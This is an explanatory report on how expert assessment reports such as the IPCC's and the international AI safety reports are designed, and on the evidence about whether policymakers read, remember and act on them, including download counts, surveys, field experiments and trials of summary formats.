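# Designing expert consensus reports that policymakers read and use

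## What a scientific assessment is and what counts as policymakers using it

A scientific assessment is a report in which a panel of experts judges what existing research shows on a question that policymakers face. Governments have commissioned assessments of the ozone layer, acid rain, biodiversity, climate change and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Planners of such a report must decide how long it should be, how to word uncertainty, whether governments must agree to the text, what happens when a panel member disagrees, and how soon to revise the findings. AI makes several of these choices harder because findings can become outdated within months and experts disagree deeply about how soon powerful systems will arrive. Judging these choices requires some idea of what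 an assessment is for and what counts as a policymaker using one.

### Judging the evidence without telling governments what to do

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines assessments as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form that should help decision makers. "Formal" means an outsider can easily tell who took part, what they produced and which authority issued it. Because an assessment must be public, advice a government scientist gives a minister in private does not count as one.

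That definition also covers many literature reviews. Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, looked at how the IPCC's physical-science group describes its own work in its latest report and found three meanings of "assessment": a survey of the published literature, an evaluation of how sound the underlying science is, and an answer to a scientific question with a stated degree of certainty (for example, how strongly the climate responds to added carbon dioxide). A reviewer can stop after the survey, but an assessment panel must also judge what the studies show together when they conflict, and how sure readers should be of that conclusion.

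The IPCC's parent organisations asked for "assessments" without saying what type. Bert Bolin, the founding chairman, later recalled that the IPCC's leaders had to develop their own procedure. They had a set of rules only by 1991. Other bodies chose differently. For example, the American programme that assessed acid rain did new research alongside its survey of old research. The form that people now associate with the word "assessment" is therefore largely the IPCC's solution to its own problems, and a panel on another subject is free to depart from it.

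A policy brief starts from a pending decision and selects the findings that bear on it, often to support one option, and its author need not cover the rest of the literature. A commission of inquiry usually ends with recommendations. Assessment panels mostly follow a convention that their reports should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the content should bear directly on the major issues policymakers face, but that the authors should not prescribe actions or solutions, so that they keep their scientific credibility and stay out of global politics. Under this convention, a climate panel can estimate how much a carbon tax at a given rate would cut emissions and what it would cost, but cannot recommend that governments levy the tax.

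In practice, assessing options and recommending them are harder to separate. Someone has to choose which options to analyse, and readers may think a text leans one way even when it recommends nothing. When the interim version of the first international report on AI safety appeared in 2024, the Irish member of its advisory panel recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues. Committees of the US National Academies, which advise the American government, often make recommendations when the agency paying for the study wants them.

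### From receipt to use

Uptake is the series of steps from a report's arrival to its effect on a decision. Someone in a ministry or legislature receives the report, opens it, reads some of it, understands what they read, believes it and uses it. Each step can fail on its own. For example, an official may understand a finding but disbelieve it because they distrust the panel, and clearer writing will not fix that.

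In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) report one of the larger attempts to count people along such a chain. In 1998, they asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities what had become of their research over the previous five years, and 1,229 gave usable answers. Of these, 868 said they had passed results on to the practitioners concerned, and 800 said the practitioners had read and understood them. Another step along, 630 said practitioners had cited their work, 534 said practitioners had tried to adopt their results, 460 said their results had influenced choices, and 412 said their results had been applied.

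The largest loss comes at the start, where 361 researchers had rarely or never passed anything on. Only 68 more, or 8 per cent, were lost between passing research on and having it understood. That figure is hard to believe, because the researchers were guessing about their own readers and an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. The survey also covers individual research projects rather than assessments, so its percentages do not apply here. The method of asking about each link separately does apply, but researchers may be the wrong people to ask about what their readers understood.

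Landry and colleagues also tested which factors predict how far researchers get up the ladder. The strongest predictor was users' receptiveness, meaning how pertinent, credible and timely the researchers thought users found the work. A 10 per cent rise in that index went with a 5.5 per cent rise in the likelihood of passing results on. A 10 per cent rise in efforts to adapt the product, for instance by making reports more readable and conclusions more specific, went with a 1.3 per cent rise. Adaptation also showed an effect at some higher rungs, but not consistently. These are correlations in self-reports, but they should still temper the hope that better drafting alone will get a report used.

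A ladder also implies that the stages of use happen in order, but they need not. A minister can act on an adviser's two-line summary without opening the report, and a speechwriter can cite a report that nobody in the department has read.

### Three kinds of use

The last link, use, covers several quite different things. The usual classification comes from the American sociologist Carol Weiss, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) contains a summary of it. Instrumental use changes a decision: officials apply a finding directly to a choice in front of them. Conceptual use changes how they understand a problem, which may alter decisions years later, or never. Tactical use justifies a position that they already hold. (Weiss also had a category for cases in which the law obliges an agency to use evidence.)

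Allocating seats in the US Congress from census results is the purest form of instrumental use, and the National Research Council treats it as an exception. Weiss thought it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances for research to influence policy decisions directly", and that conceptual use was probably the most common kind. Carrie Conaway, whose career has spanned research and education policy, highlights Weiss's remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss had some reservations about this kind of use, because ideas that seep into government this way are often oversimplified or wrong. She coined the word "endarkenment" for the result.

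*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) describes a tactical use of science in the early negotiations over acid rain in Europe, when the United Kingdom called the scientific evidence inconclusive and concluded that it did not need to act. A panel that states its uncertainty honestly makes this argument available to anyone who wants to use it. The National Research Council nevertheless defends tactical use up to a point, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore, and over time more of the dispute depends on science.

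Each kind of use has to be measured differently. To show instrumental use, an evaluator must establish what officials would have decided without the report, usually by interviewing them and tracing the decision through drafts and minutes. Clark and colleagues began with roughly that test, asking whether governments adopted policies they would not have adopted otherwise. They found that it missed much of what mattered, because effects on environmental policy are slow and indirect. They then looked more widely at what they call the issue domain, which covers who takes part in a dispute, what they want and believe, how they frame the problem, and which institutions and policies exist. An evaluator compares the domain before and after an assessment and tries to exclude changes that had other causes. This method captures conceptual use better, but it leaves much more room for interpretation.

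To identify tactical use, an evaluator needs to know whether the decision came before the evidence. In SAGE, a tool for health policy, a policymaker describes in an interview how research was used in a recent policy document, and outside raters then assess the interview and the document with a checklist. *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use* describes the scoring system, which has separate items for validating a predetermined decision and for persuading stakeholders. Such tools are rare. *Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE* lists only six earlier measures of research use in health policymaking, several of which covered only instrumental use. The National Research Council points out a difficulty that affects all of these tools, which is that officials probably cannot draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used a piece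 of knowledge. Officials who looked for supporting evidence after making a decision also have an obvious reason not to mention it.

### Why downloads and citations are weak measures

Most organisations measure what is easy to count, such as downloads. In August 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published download figures for the reports of the UN secretariat, which had produced 1,100 of them in the previous year. According to Cyprus Mail's *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025), the top 5 per cent were each downloaded more than 5,500 times, while one in five were downloaded fewer than 1,000 times. Guterres cautioned that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading." A report with few downloads is unlikely to have many readers, but a high count doesn't show that policymakers read the report. The downloads might all be by students, and the count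 doesn't distinguish a member of the public from the official who drafts the minister's briefing.

Citations in policy documents are also an imperfect measure of use, though they seem better because someone in government had to include them. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, collected 86 documents on childhood obesity that agencies in New South Wales had produced between 2000 and 2015. Only 40 of them cited any research on obesity. The researchers often could not tell why a study had been cited or whether it had influenced the document's writers. They also found passages whose writers had plainly considered research without citing it. An automatic count would miss the 24 documents that were not public.

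Commercial databases now do such counting at scale. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025) searched two of them for documents citing 110 articles from a British research unit on maternal health, then read every document they found. They excluded 14 documents that cited the articles only in lists of rejected evidence. Among the remaining citations, the median delay after publication was 183 weeks, about three and a half years. An assessment may be cited sooner than a journal article, since its readers are expecting it. But with a similar delay, the measure would be of little help to the editors of a yearly report on AI, who would publish three more editions before learning whether anyone had cited the first.

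### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The most widely used account of why some assessments have influence and others have none comes from a group of researchers around Harvard. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) name three qualities. Information is salient when it bears on a choice the reader is currently facing. It is credible when the reader thinks it meets scientific standards. Few policymakers can check this, so they go instead by things like who took part, which organisation was in charge and whether interests seem to have steered the result. Information is legitimate when the reader thinks the process was fair and took account of the reader's own values and concerns.

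Readers judge salience, credibility and legitimacy for themselves, so the same report can rate high in one country and low in another. Cash and colleagues hold that an assessment needs a minimum of all three, and that a surplus of one will not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because it addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC had problems with legitimacy when participants from developing countries objected to how few scientists and perspectives from those countries it included.

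Efforts to raise one quality can lower another, as happened in Canada's cod fishery. In the 1980s, the committee of scientists that assessed Atlantic fish stocks had very close ties to the Department of Fisheries and Oceans, which set the rules for fishing. Such ties generally help with salience, since the scientists learn what the managers need to know and the managers trust what they hear. But inshore fishermen saw the ties as political capture. They had grounds for complaint, because the stock calculations used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include inshore crews' reports of declining catches. The northern cod then collapsed. The department later opened the process to more participants, and early interviews suggested that this improved both legitimacy and credibility, so raising one quality does not always lower another.

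It is unclear how far to trust this scheme, because Clark and colleagues describe their work as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses, and they picked cases for breadth. The scheme also risks being circular. If the main sign that a report lacked salience is that its audience ignored it, then lack of salience does very little to explain why they ignored it. The scheme seems most useful as a checklist for designers to go through beforehand, with named readers in mind.

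Two findings from the same literature are reasons not to overestimate the importance of the report itself. Clark and colleagues concluded that in almost every case they had been wrong to concentrate on reports, because the influence came from contact between scientists, officials and others before and after publication. Their first advice to practitioners is to attend to the process. Andresen and colleagues, who compared scientific committees across six environmental agreements, go further and argue that a committee's design matters but seldom decides the outcome. Where political conflict is strong, consensus among scientists does not produce effective policy. Greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since the 1992 climate convention even though most governments accept the IPCC's findings, and it would be unfair to judge the IPCC's drafting by that increase.

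The process for producing a report is partly designed, and the five bodies that matter most for comparison have made very different choices about who writes the report and who gives it final approval.

| Body | Who appoints the authors | Who approves the text | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected scientific leadership, from names that governments and observer organisations put forward | Member governments, line by line for the summary for policymakers | Every five to seven years |
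| US National Academies | The Academies' own leadership | The committee, then the Academies' internal review | On request |
| US National Intelligence Estimates | The National Intelligence Council, with analysts from the intelligence agencies | The heads of the agencies | On request |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | The chair, after comments from government nominees | About once a year |
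| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The panel | Once a year |

National Intelligence Estimates are mostly secret, so they fall outside Clark and colleagues' definition. They still belong in the comparison because their authors also have to state joint judgements under uncertainty for readers with very little time.

Pouget and colleagues doubted in 2024 that any one body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to all governments at once. They wanted the UN to run a slow process modeled on the IPCC, with member states closely involved in drafting, and independent scientists to produce a separate yearly report on the most advanced AI systems. The UN instead created a panel of experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year, without governments approving the text.

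## Whether policymakers read these reports and remember the findings

No study seems to have followed a single assessment from its arrival in a government office to a decision. Researchers have instead studied separate steps in that process, with different readers for each. The evidence consists of download counts from two international organisations, a survey of British members of parliament (MPs), and studies of local governments in Brazil and the United States. Only the survey concerns an assessment in the strict sense. The results still give a rough baseline for judging better-designed reports.

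### How many people open a report

The download figures that Guterres announced in August 2025 are part of a wider review of how the UN carries out its members' instructions. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025), reports to the main UN bodies now average about 11,300 words, roughly a third over the recommended limit and 40 per cent longer than in 2005. Nearly 65 per cent of the reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads in the year. Most reports find few readers, the reviewers write, "despite the vast output, or perhaps partly because of it". They propose shortening reports, merging those on similar subjects, and sometimes replacing a full report with a briefing in person or a page of charts.

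These counts are rough. The review came out in a pre-edited version, and an editor's note left in the text gives the share of reports with fewer than 1,000 downloads as 10 per cent, while Cyprus Mail reported that Guterres said one in five. Most of the 1,100 reports also differ from an assessment. Member states request them in resolutions, and more than 60 per cent cover recurring topics. Many exist to keep delegates informed of developments, so 1,500 downloads may be plenty for a report of that kind.

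The World Bank's figures are older but better documented. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) counted downloads from the bank's website for 1,611 policy reports from the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them, or 32 per cent. Almost 40 per cent had between 1 and 100 downloads, 13 per cent had at least 250, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. Average downloads fell from 1.6 a day in a report's first year to 0.6 in its second. Of the 1,201 reports that Google Scholar covered, 1,054 had no citations.

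The third of the bank's reports that had no downloads may still have had readers. As Doemeland and Trevino point out, many reports dealt with narrow technical questions or helped to design a loan, and only 49 per cent stated that they aimed to inform public debate. People had also had little time to find the newest reports, and 41 per cent of those from 2012 had no downloads, compared with 29 per cent of those from 2008. The download count also excludes copies that bank staff handed or emailed to a ministry.

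That last gap may be the most important, because the bank's clients gave a very different account. In a survey about work completed in fiscal year 2012, clients reported in 77 per cent of their answers on policy change that the bank's work had changed a policy, a regulation or an institution. The figure is probably too high, since clients responded for only 113 of 210 projects and the bank's own team leaders could choose the respondents. But it is compatible with a download count of zero, because an official who commissioned a report can get it directly from the people who wrote it. The team leaders also rated their own reports an average of 0.83 out of 1 for informing public debate, which is harder to reconcile with the downloads because the public has to see a report before it can inform public debate.

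Sending a report directly to policymakers helps only if they read it. Few US senators are thought to have read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons before they voted on the war in 2002. Most politicians did not commission the report, so to them it is one of many outside documents, and they are likely to learn of it from the news, if at all.

### What 100 members of parliament knew

Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested whether UK MPs knew the date by which, according to the IPCC, global greenhouse gas emissions must peak if warming is to stay within 1.5 °C. They chose this finding because news outlets from the *Guardian* to the *Daily Mail* had reported it, so an MP could know the date without opening the report. They also regarded the British parliament as a favourable case, since it passed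 an influential climate law in 2008 and was the first national parliament to declare a climate emergency.

The polling company Savanta asked 100 MPs the question in September and October 2023, about a year and a half after the IPCC published the finding. Savanta told them that a 2022 IPCC report had given a date for the peak and asked them to choose from six years, making their best guess if they were unsure. The answers, weighted by party, region, gender and age, were as follows.

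| Year chosen | Share of MPs |
|---|---|
| 2025 (the IPCC's date) | 14.9% |
| 2030 | 30.8% |
| 2035 | 23.3% |
| 2040 | 11.7% |
| 2045 | 3.0% |
| 2050 | 16.3% |

Of the 100 MPs who responded, 15 correctly picked 2025. Someone choosing at random among the six years would be right 17 per cent of the time. With a sample this small, the true share of MPs who would pick 2025 could be anywhere from about 9 to 23 per cent, so the result doesn't show that MPs did worse than chance. But nothing in it suggests that they remembered the finding, and some of the 15 were presumably guessing.

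Kenny and Geese suspect that some MPs who wrongly chose 2050 were thinking of Britain's target of net zero emissions by that year. The year 2030 may have been popular for a similar reason, since the same IPCC summary said that emissions must fall by 43 per cent by then. If so, some of these MPs had remembered a real date but attached it to the wrong claim. Any report that gives several dates risks this confusion.

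MPs also knew no more than the people they represent. When another company asked 2,002 members of the British public the same question later that autumn, the answers followed almost the same pattern, and just under 15 per cent again chose 2025. In Germany the figure was 10 per cent. This would be expected if MPs, like the public, had learned of the finding from the news, but Kenny and Geese did not ask where anyone had heard it.

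Twenty-seven per cent of Labour MPs chose 2025, compared with 8.5 per cent of Conservative MPs. The size of this gap is very uncertain because those percentages represent only about nine of 32 Labour MPs and four of 51 Conservatives. But a much larger sample of voters showed a gap in the same direction between the two parties. The MPs and voters all had access to the same IPCC text and news coverage.

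Kenny and Geese say they cannot tell from one question whether MPs know other IPCC findings any better. They point to a 2010 survey of Peruvian legislators, in which Takahashi and Meisner found poor knowledge of ten statements based on the IPCC's 2007 report, so the British result is not the only one of its kind. Savanta does not invite ministers, who are not allowed to express opinions that differ from government policy. Ministers have departments to run and civil servants to brief them, and they may well have done better. Since nobody asked the same MPs in April 2022, we also cannot tell from the survey which of them forgot the date and which never heard it. And an MP can vote sensibly on climate policy without remembering the date.

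### A headline that misled careful readers

"2025" was itself a poor summary of the science. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* says that emissions peak "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in modelled pathways that keep warming to 1.5 °C. Axios' *Major UN climate change report* (2022), like much of the press, turned this into a need for emissions to peak by 2025. McGrath's *Climate change* (2022), for the BBC, reported that less than two weeks after publication, scientists who had worked on the report were complaining that the finding had been widely misinterpreted. Readers took it to mean that emissions could rise for another three years, but in the pathways the IPCC used, emissions were already falling between 2020 and 2025.

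The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change*, a fuller text of the same story, gives the scientists' explanations. The models work in five-year steps, so 2025 is the next date after 2020, and the authors could not be more precise. The pandemic had also delayed the report by about a year, while most of the model runs assumed a peak in 2020. According to Edward Byers, a contributing author, scientists and government delegates debated at length whether the summary could use words such as "now" or "immediately", which some objected would soon be out of date. Glen Peters, a lead author, called the final wording "unfortunate". Even this article, written to correct the press, misquoted the IPCC's sentence, changing "before 2025" to "by 2025".

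An MP who understood the science well would therefore have wanted to answer that emissions should already have peaked, but Savanta's list didn't include that option. The survey is a better test of whether MPs remembered a headline than of whether they understood the science. A politician could have read the summary, understood the sentence as written, remembered it for 18 months and still believed something false. Even so, more than half of the MPs chose 2035 or later, which is wrong on any reading.

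### When a briefing changes policy

A politician who knows a finding may still not act on it. The best experimental evidence on whether politicians act on what they learn comes from Brazil, where directly elected mayors have considerable power over local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run there with the national confederation of municipalities.

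In one study by Hjort and colleagues, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real trial of such a programme, using tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. Their bids averaged the equivalent of about $36, so they wanted the information. Officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it on average, although around a quarter did not change theirs at all. The study found little sign that officials discounted results that contradicted their earlier views.

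The officials were less good at judging how much weight a study should get. A trial from Colombia was almost 11 times the size of one from Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, a person who followed the rules of probability would have given the Colombian trial about 11 times the weight, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times. Readers who receive studies one by one are likely to overrate the small ones relative to the large. An assessment panel can help, because its job is to weigh studies against each other.

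The other experiment measured effects on policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, which had increased payment in several trials. An instructor presented the research for 30 minutes, took questions for 15 minutes and handed out a printed brief. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers telephoned municipal officials without knowing whether their mayor had been invited, and reached 81 per cent of the municipalities.

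In the comparison group, 31.7 per cent of officials said that their municipality used such reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who did not attend, the gain was roughly 4 points.

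If the effect is real, it is large for a 45-minute session. It also seems to have spread beyond the mayors, because tax officials in those municipalities who had not attended later gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work. But reminder letters are among the easiest policies to adopt, since they are cheap, simple and politically harmless. Hjort and colleagues also concede that recommending the letters without citing any research might have worked just as well. The mayors also heard the findings from an organisation they trusted, at an event they were already attending.

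Hjort and colleagues also emailed a link to the brief to mayors who had been invited to the session but did not come. Relatively few clicked it. This fits the view of Clark and colleagues that influence comes mostly from contact between people, although Hjort and colleagues did not set out to compare a document with a meeting, and mayors who skipped the session were probably less interested to begin with.

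### When officials know the result and nothing changes

Cities ought to be most likely to use findings from trials they ran themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 randomised trials run in 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. In each trial, city staff worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes to government letters and emails. A typical trial compared an ordinary letter about an unpaid fine with a simplified one. City staff helped design the new version, and lawyers and communications teams approved it. After the trial, the consultants presented the results and left a short report in plain language. DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year asking every department involved what it was now sending.

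The cities had adopted a tested version after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. Ignorance of the results does not explain why they didn't do so after the other 53. When city staff mentioned the results of their trial, sometimes years afterwards, they recalled them correctly in 14 cases out of 15. Staff who brought up the results unprompted probably remembered them better than most, but this finding is still very different from the one in the House of Commons.

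The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 25 per cent of the changes that showed no benefit or did harm, 25 per cent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30 per cent of those with a significant positive result. The size of the benefit seemed to matter somewhat more. Adoption rose from 17 per cent in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38 per cent in the third with the largest, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

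Cities were more likely to adopt a new version of a letter or email if they had already been sending one before the trial. They did so in 14 of 21 such cases (67 per cent), compared with 6 of 52 cases (12 per cent) where the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar units, to forecast the results, and on average they expected a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 55.

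The likely explanation is organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month has staff and a budget for it, and only has to replace the text. After a trial with a new letter, somebody has to decide to send it again and find the people to do so, or the letter stops. In the trials with new messages, the low adoption came entirely from cities that sent nothing afterwards.

These trials did not randomly assign which messages were new, so something else could explain the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the gap was just as large between trials within the same city, so it does not come from well-run cities already having more letters. It was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage is not the reason either. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the research had persuaded more of the municipalities that already sent taxpayers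 a reminder, though they note that another model could explain the same pattern.

When asked what would help them adopt successful changes, city employees said a key factor was making adoption a priority for decision-makers, which they put ahead of money, staffing and training. They put stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

This result is uncomfortable for people who write assessments, because evidence is what they have to offer. But it should not be generalized too far, because the city officials were choosing between versions of a letter, where relying on weak evidence does little harm. On a costly or contested question, weak evidence gives opponents an easy reason to refuse, as the British government did over acid rain. Strong evidence may be necessary in such cases, but not enough to bring about action.

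### Which failures a better report could repair

In these studies, 85 per cent of MPs missed the date, 73 per cent of city trials led to no adoption, and 32 per cent of World Bank reports had no downloads. These percentages describe different people and different tasks, so ranking the steps by failure rate would mean little. Where the process fails probably depends on the reader. For politicians with no direct responsibility for a subject, it usually fails early, because the finding never reaches them or they don't remember it. For officials who do have responsibility, it fails most often at the last step, when they know the finding but don't act on it. That step looks like the weakest overall, because it failed in nearly three-quarters of the American trials even though every earlier step had been made as reliable as anyone could reasonably make it.

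Authors have most control over the early steps, in which policymakers read, understand and remember a report. They can shorten it, and experiments on summary formats show how much that helps. They can also test a headline on outsiders before publishing it. Asking a few readers to explain "at the latest before 2025" in their own words would probably have exposed the problem with that phrase in an afternoon. Finally, authors can limit the number of dates and figures a reader has to remember.

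Panels also have some control over how their findings are delivered. They can set aside money and authors' time for briefings at meetings that officials already attend, instead of spending everything on the text. The Brazilian experiment supports this approach, but it tested a briefing on a single measure that mayors could adopt on their own, and few findings in an assessment point to such a specific action.

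The American results suggest finding out beforehand what governments are already due to revise, which panels do less often. If a department will update a safety standard or a procurement rule next spring, it can use a relevant finding in that update. The panel can do this without recommending anything, so it stays within the convention against prescribing policy. This will be harder for AI than for older subjects, because many governments have had little time to build routines for such updates. A finding with no office to receive it is likely to be dropped, like the new letters that cities stopped sending.

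Authors can do very little about leaders' priorities, a policy's cost or the views of readers' parties, so the possible gains are modest. The Brazilian session had a trusted host and covered a cheap, uncontroversial policy, yet only about 4 in every 100 municipalities whose mayors were invited adopted the policy as a result. The same rate across the UN's 193 member states would be about eight governments.

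## How length and summary layers affect readers

Most officials who receive a 200-page report will read only a small part of it, so panels publish their findings at several lengths. Researchers have tested summaries in a handful of trials, nearly all in medicine. These trials suggest that a well-designed summary can help people find and understand a result quickly. The evidence that summaries make policymakers use research more is much weaker.

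### What goes in each layer

A layered summary presents one set of findings at several lengths, each pointing to the next longer one. In the 1:3:25 layout, readers choose between one page of main messages, a three-page summary and a 25-page report. Health researchers call this kind of layout "graded entry". Petkovic, Welch and colleagues cite an earlier review that listed graded entry among the features that might help policymakers use research (*Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, 2018). But none of the six trials they found tested those page counts, so 1:3:25 is only a sensible convention.

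A systematic review of farming programmes that aim to improve children's nutrition in developing countries can illustrate what each layer should contain. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question and judge them together. This one found that people grew and ate more of the foods the programmes promoted, and that vitamin A intake rose, particularly with home gardens. It found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, but the studies may have been too small to detect one.

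The full report has to list the studies, describe what each one measured and explain how the reviewers judged them. A middle layer can drop the individual studies but needs all the main findings and the reason for doubting the last one. The top layer might have room for only one sentence, such as "Home gardens raise vitamin A intake, but existing studies are too small to show whether children end up better nourished." Readers will think the programmes work if an editor cuts everything after the comma, or that they fail if the editor keeps only the lack of proof that nutrition improves.

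Readers also need a way to get from the summary to the full report. In a summary for policymakers, IPCC authors put the numbers of the relevant chapter sections in brackets after each statement. An official who doubts a statement can turn to that section and look up the studies it cites. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* (Amelung, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), co-written by a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on health, describes a drawback. Authors have to support every statement as fully as they can within a strict page limit (25 pages for everything about health), so they pack the detail into dense sentences and crowded charts.

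Each layer of summary usually drops a condition or a reason. The IPCC's headline about emissions peaking "at the latest before 2025" left out the reason for the date, which was that the models used five-year steps. Even expert readers can miss information in a footnote. In one of the trials that Petkovic and colleagues reviewed, 88 specialists who were writing a clinical guideline received one of two versions of an evidence table. When the period that the risks referred to appeared in the table itself, 58 per cent correctly answered a question about it, compared with 11 per cent when it appeared in a footnote to the table.

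### The layers of the AI reports

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report comes in three lengths, and the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, comes in two. The reading times below assume 240 words a minute and 400 words a page. The words-per-page figure is a guess, and technical text takes longer to read.

| Report | Layer | Pages | Rough reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
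| International AI Safety Report | Executive summary | 3 | 5 minutes |
| International AI Safety Report | Extended summary | 20 | 33 minutes |
| International AI Safety Report | Full report | About 220 | 6 hours |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Executive summary | 3 | 5 minutes |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Full report | 58 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

At 240 words a minute, a summary of 10,518 words takes about 44 minutes to read and one of 1,500 words takes about six. An official can read the shorter one between meetings but has to set aside time for the longer one, which most ministers will not do for a subject outside their own department.

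Ministers may not read even the three-page executive summary, because their advisers write notes for them. The summary therefore has to make sense to a minister who does open it, and also help an adviser decide whether the report deserves a note and what the note should say. An adviser who expects questions afterwards needs something like the 20-page version, with enough evidence to answer "how do they know?" Analysts in a ministry or regulator need the chapters to work out whether a finding applies to their own country's schools, hospitals or power grid.

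The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no version between three and 58 pages long, so an adviser with half an hour has to pick out sections. The panel plans to publish thematic briefs on new or fast-moving issues, which may fill part of this gap. The report's web page lists the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. An adviser who reads a claim in the Spanish or Arabic summary therefore cannot look up the supporting evidence in the same language. Machine translation has made this much less of a barrier, but the adviser then relies on wording that the panel has not checked.

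### Whether summaries improve understanding

*Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports the largest effect in this literature, from one of the smallest trials. It tested a one-page table for the systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international network of medical researchers. The table lists a treatment's most important outcomes, with the size of the effect and the quality of the evidence for each. At a meeting of Cochrane staff, 33 people received a review with or without the table and answered questions about the risk of blood clots with and without compression stockings.

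Of the 15 people who had the table, 93 per cent gave the correct risk without stockings, compared with 44 per cent of the 18 who had only the review. For the risk with stockings, the figures were 87 and 11 per cent. People with the table took an average of 90 seconds to find the key information, compared with four minutes for the others.

Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that they needed 58 people in each group, but stopped at 33 in total because they were short of time and money and the effect was already so large. Stopping a trial because the early results look good tends to exaggerate the effect. Still, policymakers would probably do no better than the participants, who worked for the organisation that publishes the reviews. Only two of the 18 participants given a review without a table could find a basic result in it.

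An earlier trial by the same researchers measured reader satisfaction. The 72 participants were mostly health professionals, many of them new to this kind of research. With a table, 68 per cent agreed that the results for important outcomes were easy to find, compared with 40 per cent without one. But in the discussion afterwards, many participants could not work out the risk for treated patients, because the table gave it as a difference ("9 fewer per 1,000"). Rosenbaum and colleagues replaced the difference with the risk itself before running the second trial. They warn that satisfaction can be a misleading measure, and cite several studies of graphs in which people made worse decisions with the designs they preferred.

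A later trial, *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1* (2016), compared the standard table with a redesigned one among 290 health professionals, researchers and guideline writers. According to Petkovic and colleagues, the new table, which had a column giving the difference in risk between two groups, raised the share of correct answers to a question about that difference by 63 percentage points. On several other questions, scores for the two tables were within seven points of each other. Rosenbaum's second trial fits the same pattern. People did well when the table printed the number they needed, and much worse when they had to find it in the text or calculate it. Authors who know which two or three numbers an official will need can probably help a great deal by printing exactly those.

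The trial closest to the situation of an assessment panel's readers gave a less encouraging result. Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*, ran it at a 2010 workshop in Nairobi, where doctors, nurses, trainers and officials met to write national newborn care guidelines. A month beforehand, everyone received evidence on three topics, each in a different format: a systematic review alone, a systematic review with a summary table, and a graded-entry pack containing a short summary, a narrative report on how the findings applied in Kenya, and the full review.

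Sixty-five of the 70 participants answered the questions, with the packs in front of them and up to 45 minutes allowed. They got 70 per cent right with the review alone, 61 per cent with the added table and 62 per cent with the graded-entry pack. The differences were not statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the graded-entry pack runs from about 24 points worse than the review alone to about 4 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely. Participants nevertheless rated the pack's evidence about half a point clearer and easier to find than the review's, on a scale of up to five points. Fifty-three per cent preferred the narrative report to the full review, and 25 per cent preferred the reverse.

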